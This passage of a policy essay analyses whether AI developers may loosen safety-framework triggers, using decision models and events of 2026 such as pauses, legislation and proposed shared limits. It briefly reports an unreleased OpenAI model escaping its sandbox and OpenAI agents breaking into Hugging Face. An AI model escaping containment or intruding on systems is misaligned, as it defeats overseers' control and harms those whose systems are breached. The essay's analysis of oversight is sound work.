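More uncertainty justifies an earlier trigger only if acting late is a worse mistake than acting early. If the two mistakes are equally bad, uncertainty makes no difference, and if acting early is worse, more uncertainty justifies a later trigger. So opponents of revision need the premise that acting late is worse, as well as a premise about ignorance. Most people would probably accept that acting late is worse for harms on the scale that the frameworks cover.

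Defenders of revision can use the same calculation. Suppose the company starts with a standard deviation of 20 and a trigger of 74, and research then halves the standard deviation without changing the mean. The best trigger rises to 87. Keeping the old trigger would give an expected loss of about 26, compared with 18 at the new one. The company should then loosen the trigger, even if it considers acting too late nine times as bad as acting too early.

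But research can also lower the mean. If the company's best guess falls to 85 and the standard deviation to 10, the best trigger is 72, which is slightly stricter than before. And if the research is inconclusive, as the laboratory trials in biology were, the trigger should stay roughly where it is.

Difficulty complying with a requirement is a much weaker reason to loosen it. If safeguards take longer to build than the company expected, it needs more warning, so the trigger has to come earlier. If safeguards cost more than expected, acting early does become more expensive. Tripling their cost would lower the ratio from nine to three and, with a standard deviation of 20, move the best trigger from 74 to 87. A defender can fairly say that this is knowledge too. But the ratio should reflect costs to everyone, and a sale that Anthropic loses to OpenAI costs Anthropic far more than it costs the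 public. A company that wants a later trigger should therefore explain what it has learned about the danger, or about the cost of its safeguards to other people, and not just that it found the requirement hard to meet.

### Waiting in order to learn

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave another reason for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop land when the benefits are uncertain and the development cannot be undone. Preserving the land keeps both options open. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore sometimes preserve it when development looks slightly better on current evidence. This is true even if they don't mind taking risks.

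Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible, because the developer can't get them back. Suppose that publishing brings a benefit of 12, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and will cause harm of 100. The expected value is 12 − 10 = 2, so publishing looks worthwhile. Waiting six months would reduce the benefit to 9, but by then a test would show whether the model is dangerous. The developer would publish only if the model is safe, which has a 90% chance, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

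If the test never raises a false alarm, it only has to catch about a third of dangerous models for waiting to be better. But if the developer would learn nothing in those six months, publishing afterwards would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, and publishing at once would be better.

So the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to explain why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 and supports one now. He thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the risks of misbehaviour in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly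 reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, meaning work on getting models to act as people intend.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. If Amodei is right, waiting is much more useful now than in 2023, so Anthropic made a general promise to pause when a pause would have taught it little and dropped the promise as pauses were becoming useful. He could answer that the slowdown he wants is a coordinated one.

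Irreversibility can also count against waiting. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, only development is irreversible, but a company that pauses may lose its lead permanently, even though it can end the pause whenever it likes.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

If acting too late is worse than acting too early, a framework should be easier to tighten than to loosen. Executives could adopt a stricter threshold immediately. Before adopting a looser one, they would have to publish evidence that the danger begins later than they had feared, or that they are now more certain where it begins, and wait for outsiders to review the evidence.

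Several developers have endorsed parts of this idea. Anthropic's first policy set a special condition that applied only to loosening, because the company could imagine loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the company's proposed limits on superhuman AI could "increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. This is very close to the rule that loosening must come from knowledge, although Altman would also raise the limits as human capabilities grow. Amodei wants any federal safety law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a law, states could add stricter rules in most areas but not weaker ones, though Congress could still lower the floor.

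Karnofsky's best argument against a presumption of this kind is that it makes the first draft less ambitious. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. This is a real drawback of one-way revision, since drafters who can't loosen a commitment later will promise only what they are sure they can deliver.

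Errors would also accumulate under a complete ban on loosening. Suppose a company estimates the danger point five times, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. If it adopts a new estimate only when it is stricter than the current one, it ends up with the lowest of the five, which will be about 12 points too low on average. Requiring good evidence for loosening avoids most of this problem, because the company can still correct an estimate that was too strict. It should also discourage drafters less than a ban would, since they know they can loosen a limit later if they have good evidence.

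### Precautions that carry their own risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. A strict system for approving medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays drugs that would have saved others. If regulators must avoid any decision that might cause serious harm, they can neither approve a new drug nor hold it back. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

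AI precautions have similar drawbacks. A delay could hold back medical research or tools for finding software flaws before attackers do. The trigger calculation also gives absurd results with extreme inputs. If acting late is 99 times as bad as acting early and the standard deviation is 50, the best trigger is below zero, which would mean developers should have stopped before building anything. Anyone who gets this answer should check the basis for the 99 and the 50 before acting on it.

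Sunstein's objection works well against the slogan "better safe than sorry" but less well against the calculation, which already includes both kinds of mistake. It gives people a reason to argue about the ratio, and it could justify a later threshold, even for a company without competitors, if someone showed that the precautions themselves do a lot of harm. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself supports extra protection against catastrophic harms, and giving something up to keep options open where a harm would be irreversible. An opponent of revision could accept nearly all of that.

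### What strict terms cost inside a company

Karnofsky's objection is more practical. He wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", though he says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. Strict terms that bring little safety invite compliance with the letter alone, take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, and can provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

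Opponents of revision say that the less a company knows, the stricter it should be. He argues nearly the opposite, that the less confident a company is that a commitment is good, the more it should worry that the commitment will push it towards the wrong action.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different unknowns. A company should set an early trigger if it doesn't know where danger begins, and avoid fixing a detailed list of safeguards years ahead if it doesn't know which ones work. A framework can do both by setting an early trigger and requiring the company to show that the risk is low, using whatever methods look best at the time. Anthropic's 2024 suggestion was close to this. It would have left the choice of security controls until later but kept the duty to pause.

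Wasted effort and compliance with only the letter of a framework are therefore good reasons to change how it specifies safeguards, whatever competitors do. They are weaker reasons to move the trigger, and weaker still to remove the duty to wait. The backlash, unlike these two problems, depends on politics. Karnofsky says the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required.

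His argument also relies on his expectation that modest improvements in safety will reduce the danger somewhat. He rejects the idea that developers must either do dramatically better than they are on track to do or face almost certain disaster. If he is right, it makes sense to give up some strictness in exchange for cooperation. But if safeguards do little until they reach a high standard, a company could meet many achievable goals and hardly reduce the risk. This disagreement probably explains much of the dispute over the rewrite, and evidence about how frameworks have worked so far can't settle it.

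### Reasons not to act alone

Anthropic argues that a careful developer who slows down while others continue hands the lead to less careful ones. Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He adds that a voluntary pause without regulation behind it was never a core goal of these policies.

A competitor's behaviour doesn't change what Anthropic's model can do, so it is no reason to think the threshold is in the wrong place. But it can change what the company should do on reaching the threshold. In the trigger calculation, losing the lead increases the downside of acting early, perhaps by a lot, but only for a company that acts alone. If everyone had to stop at the same point, this added downside would mostly disappear.

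That suggests a test of whether competition was really the reason. If it was, Anthropic should support the same conditions once they apply to everyone, and it largely does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's
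- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- pacing the frontier

The last of these would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. This closely resembles the if-then commitment Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. Still, a company risks little by supporting a law that looks unlikely to pass.

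Anthropic's speed limits give a rough idea of how much it thinks competition matters. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. So it is willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it thinks everyone should wait, though it may lengthen its own wait later.

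Amodei has reasons besides competition for rejecting a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is specifically an objection to pausing alone. thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei's answer is no, as thezvi expects, better coordination would not change his mind, and he would have to defend his claim that AI can be built safely. thezvi finds no explanation of that claim in the essay.

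Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This reverses the burden of proof in the old policy, though the two promises sound similar. The old policy made Anthropic wait unless it could show that it had met the conditions for going ahead, so unclear evidence required stricter safeguards or a pause. Amodei's promise allows work to continue in that case, until Anthropic is convinced of the danger. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would recognise the moment to stop.

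Karnofsky says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for a unilateral pause, and may adapt it for publication. If even a rough list were public and those circumstances arose, outsiders could ask why the company had not paused.

### Whether the political premise still holds

Anthropic cited three problems when it announced the February rewrite: ambiguous evidence of risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that were very hard to meet alone. It said safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

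That last statement was out of date within months. In June, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, and OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the next day. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act in the same period. In September, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House also published an accord that, according to Amodei, encouraged steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

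Developers also began to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement could be difficult. The same month, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which drew support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but thezvi says neither company has given them the full access it promised.

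On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and would delay training further if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to areas such as alignment and security. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

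Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. He also says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is at most about a ninth of that. Both comparisons support his view that one company acting alone can gain only a little time.

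OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits within hours of Amodei's essay. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can reliably monitor what its model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal builds on a November 22 essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. OpenAI says that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason to want them.

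Karnofsky made two predictions in February that these events can test. He didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Read strictly, this prediction has mostly held up. Anthropic's delay came after it had dropped the general duty that might have required a delay, and Amodei described the delay as holding the company to a higher standard. OpenAI's August pause on some of its Astra work comes closest to being a counterexample, since it followed a finding under the Preparedness Framework. But companies have been more willing to slow down than readers of Karnofsky's post would have expected.

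He also predicted that a company pausing alone would look deluded and help its competitors raise money. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks, many things move a share price, and a six-week delay is far milder than the pause he had in mind. But it does suggest that investors didn't see modest caution as a disaster. By then the public had seen OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, so the same announcement might have been received less well in February.

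Karnofsky had argued that the race to powerful AI was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a general slowdown but races because it fears the others will. OpenAI's complaint about what it would lose by pausing alone sounds very much like that dilemma. If OpenAI and Anthropic both mean what they say, an agreement between them would be easier than he expected. But it would do less about the companies just behind them, which were his main concern.

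Almost none of this is binding yet, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published for its preferred measure of progress, as InfoCom reports. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to build voluntary standards "with or without government support". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei agrees that voluntary action by single companies isn't enough.

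The political premise was therefore reasonable in February but is considerably weaker now. The other two problems have changed less. Evidence has become much clearer about hacking but not about biology, and politics alone can't protect a model's weights from the most capable states.

If a hostile climate was a reason to loosen the policy in February, a friendlier one should be a reason to tighten it. Anthropic could start by writing the 14-day wait into its policy, since it has already shown it can tolerate the delay. It could also promise longer delays that take effect when other leading developers accept the same terms, which would address its objection to acting alone. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise its recent steps over time.
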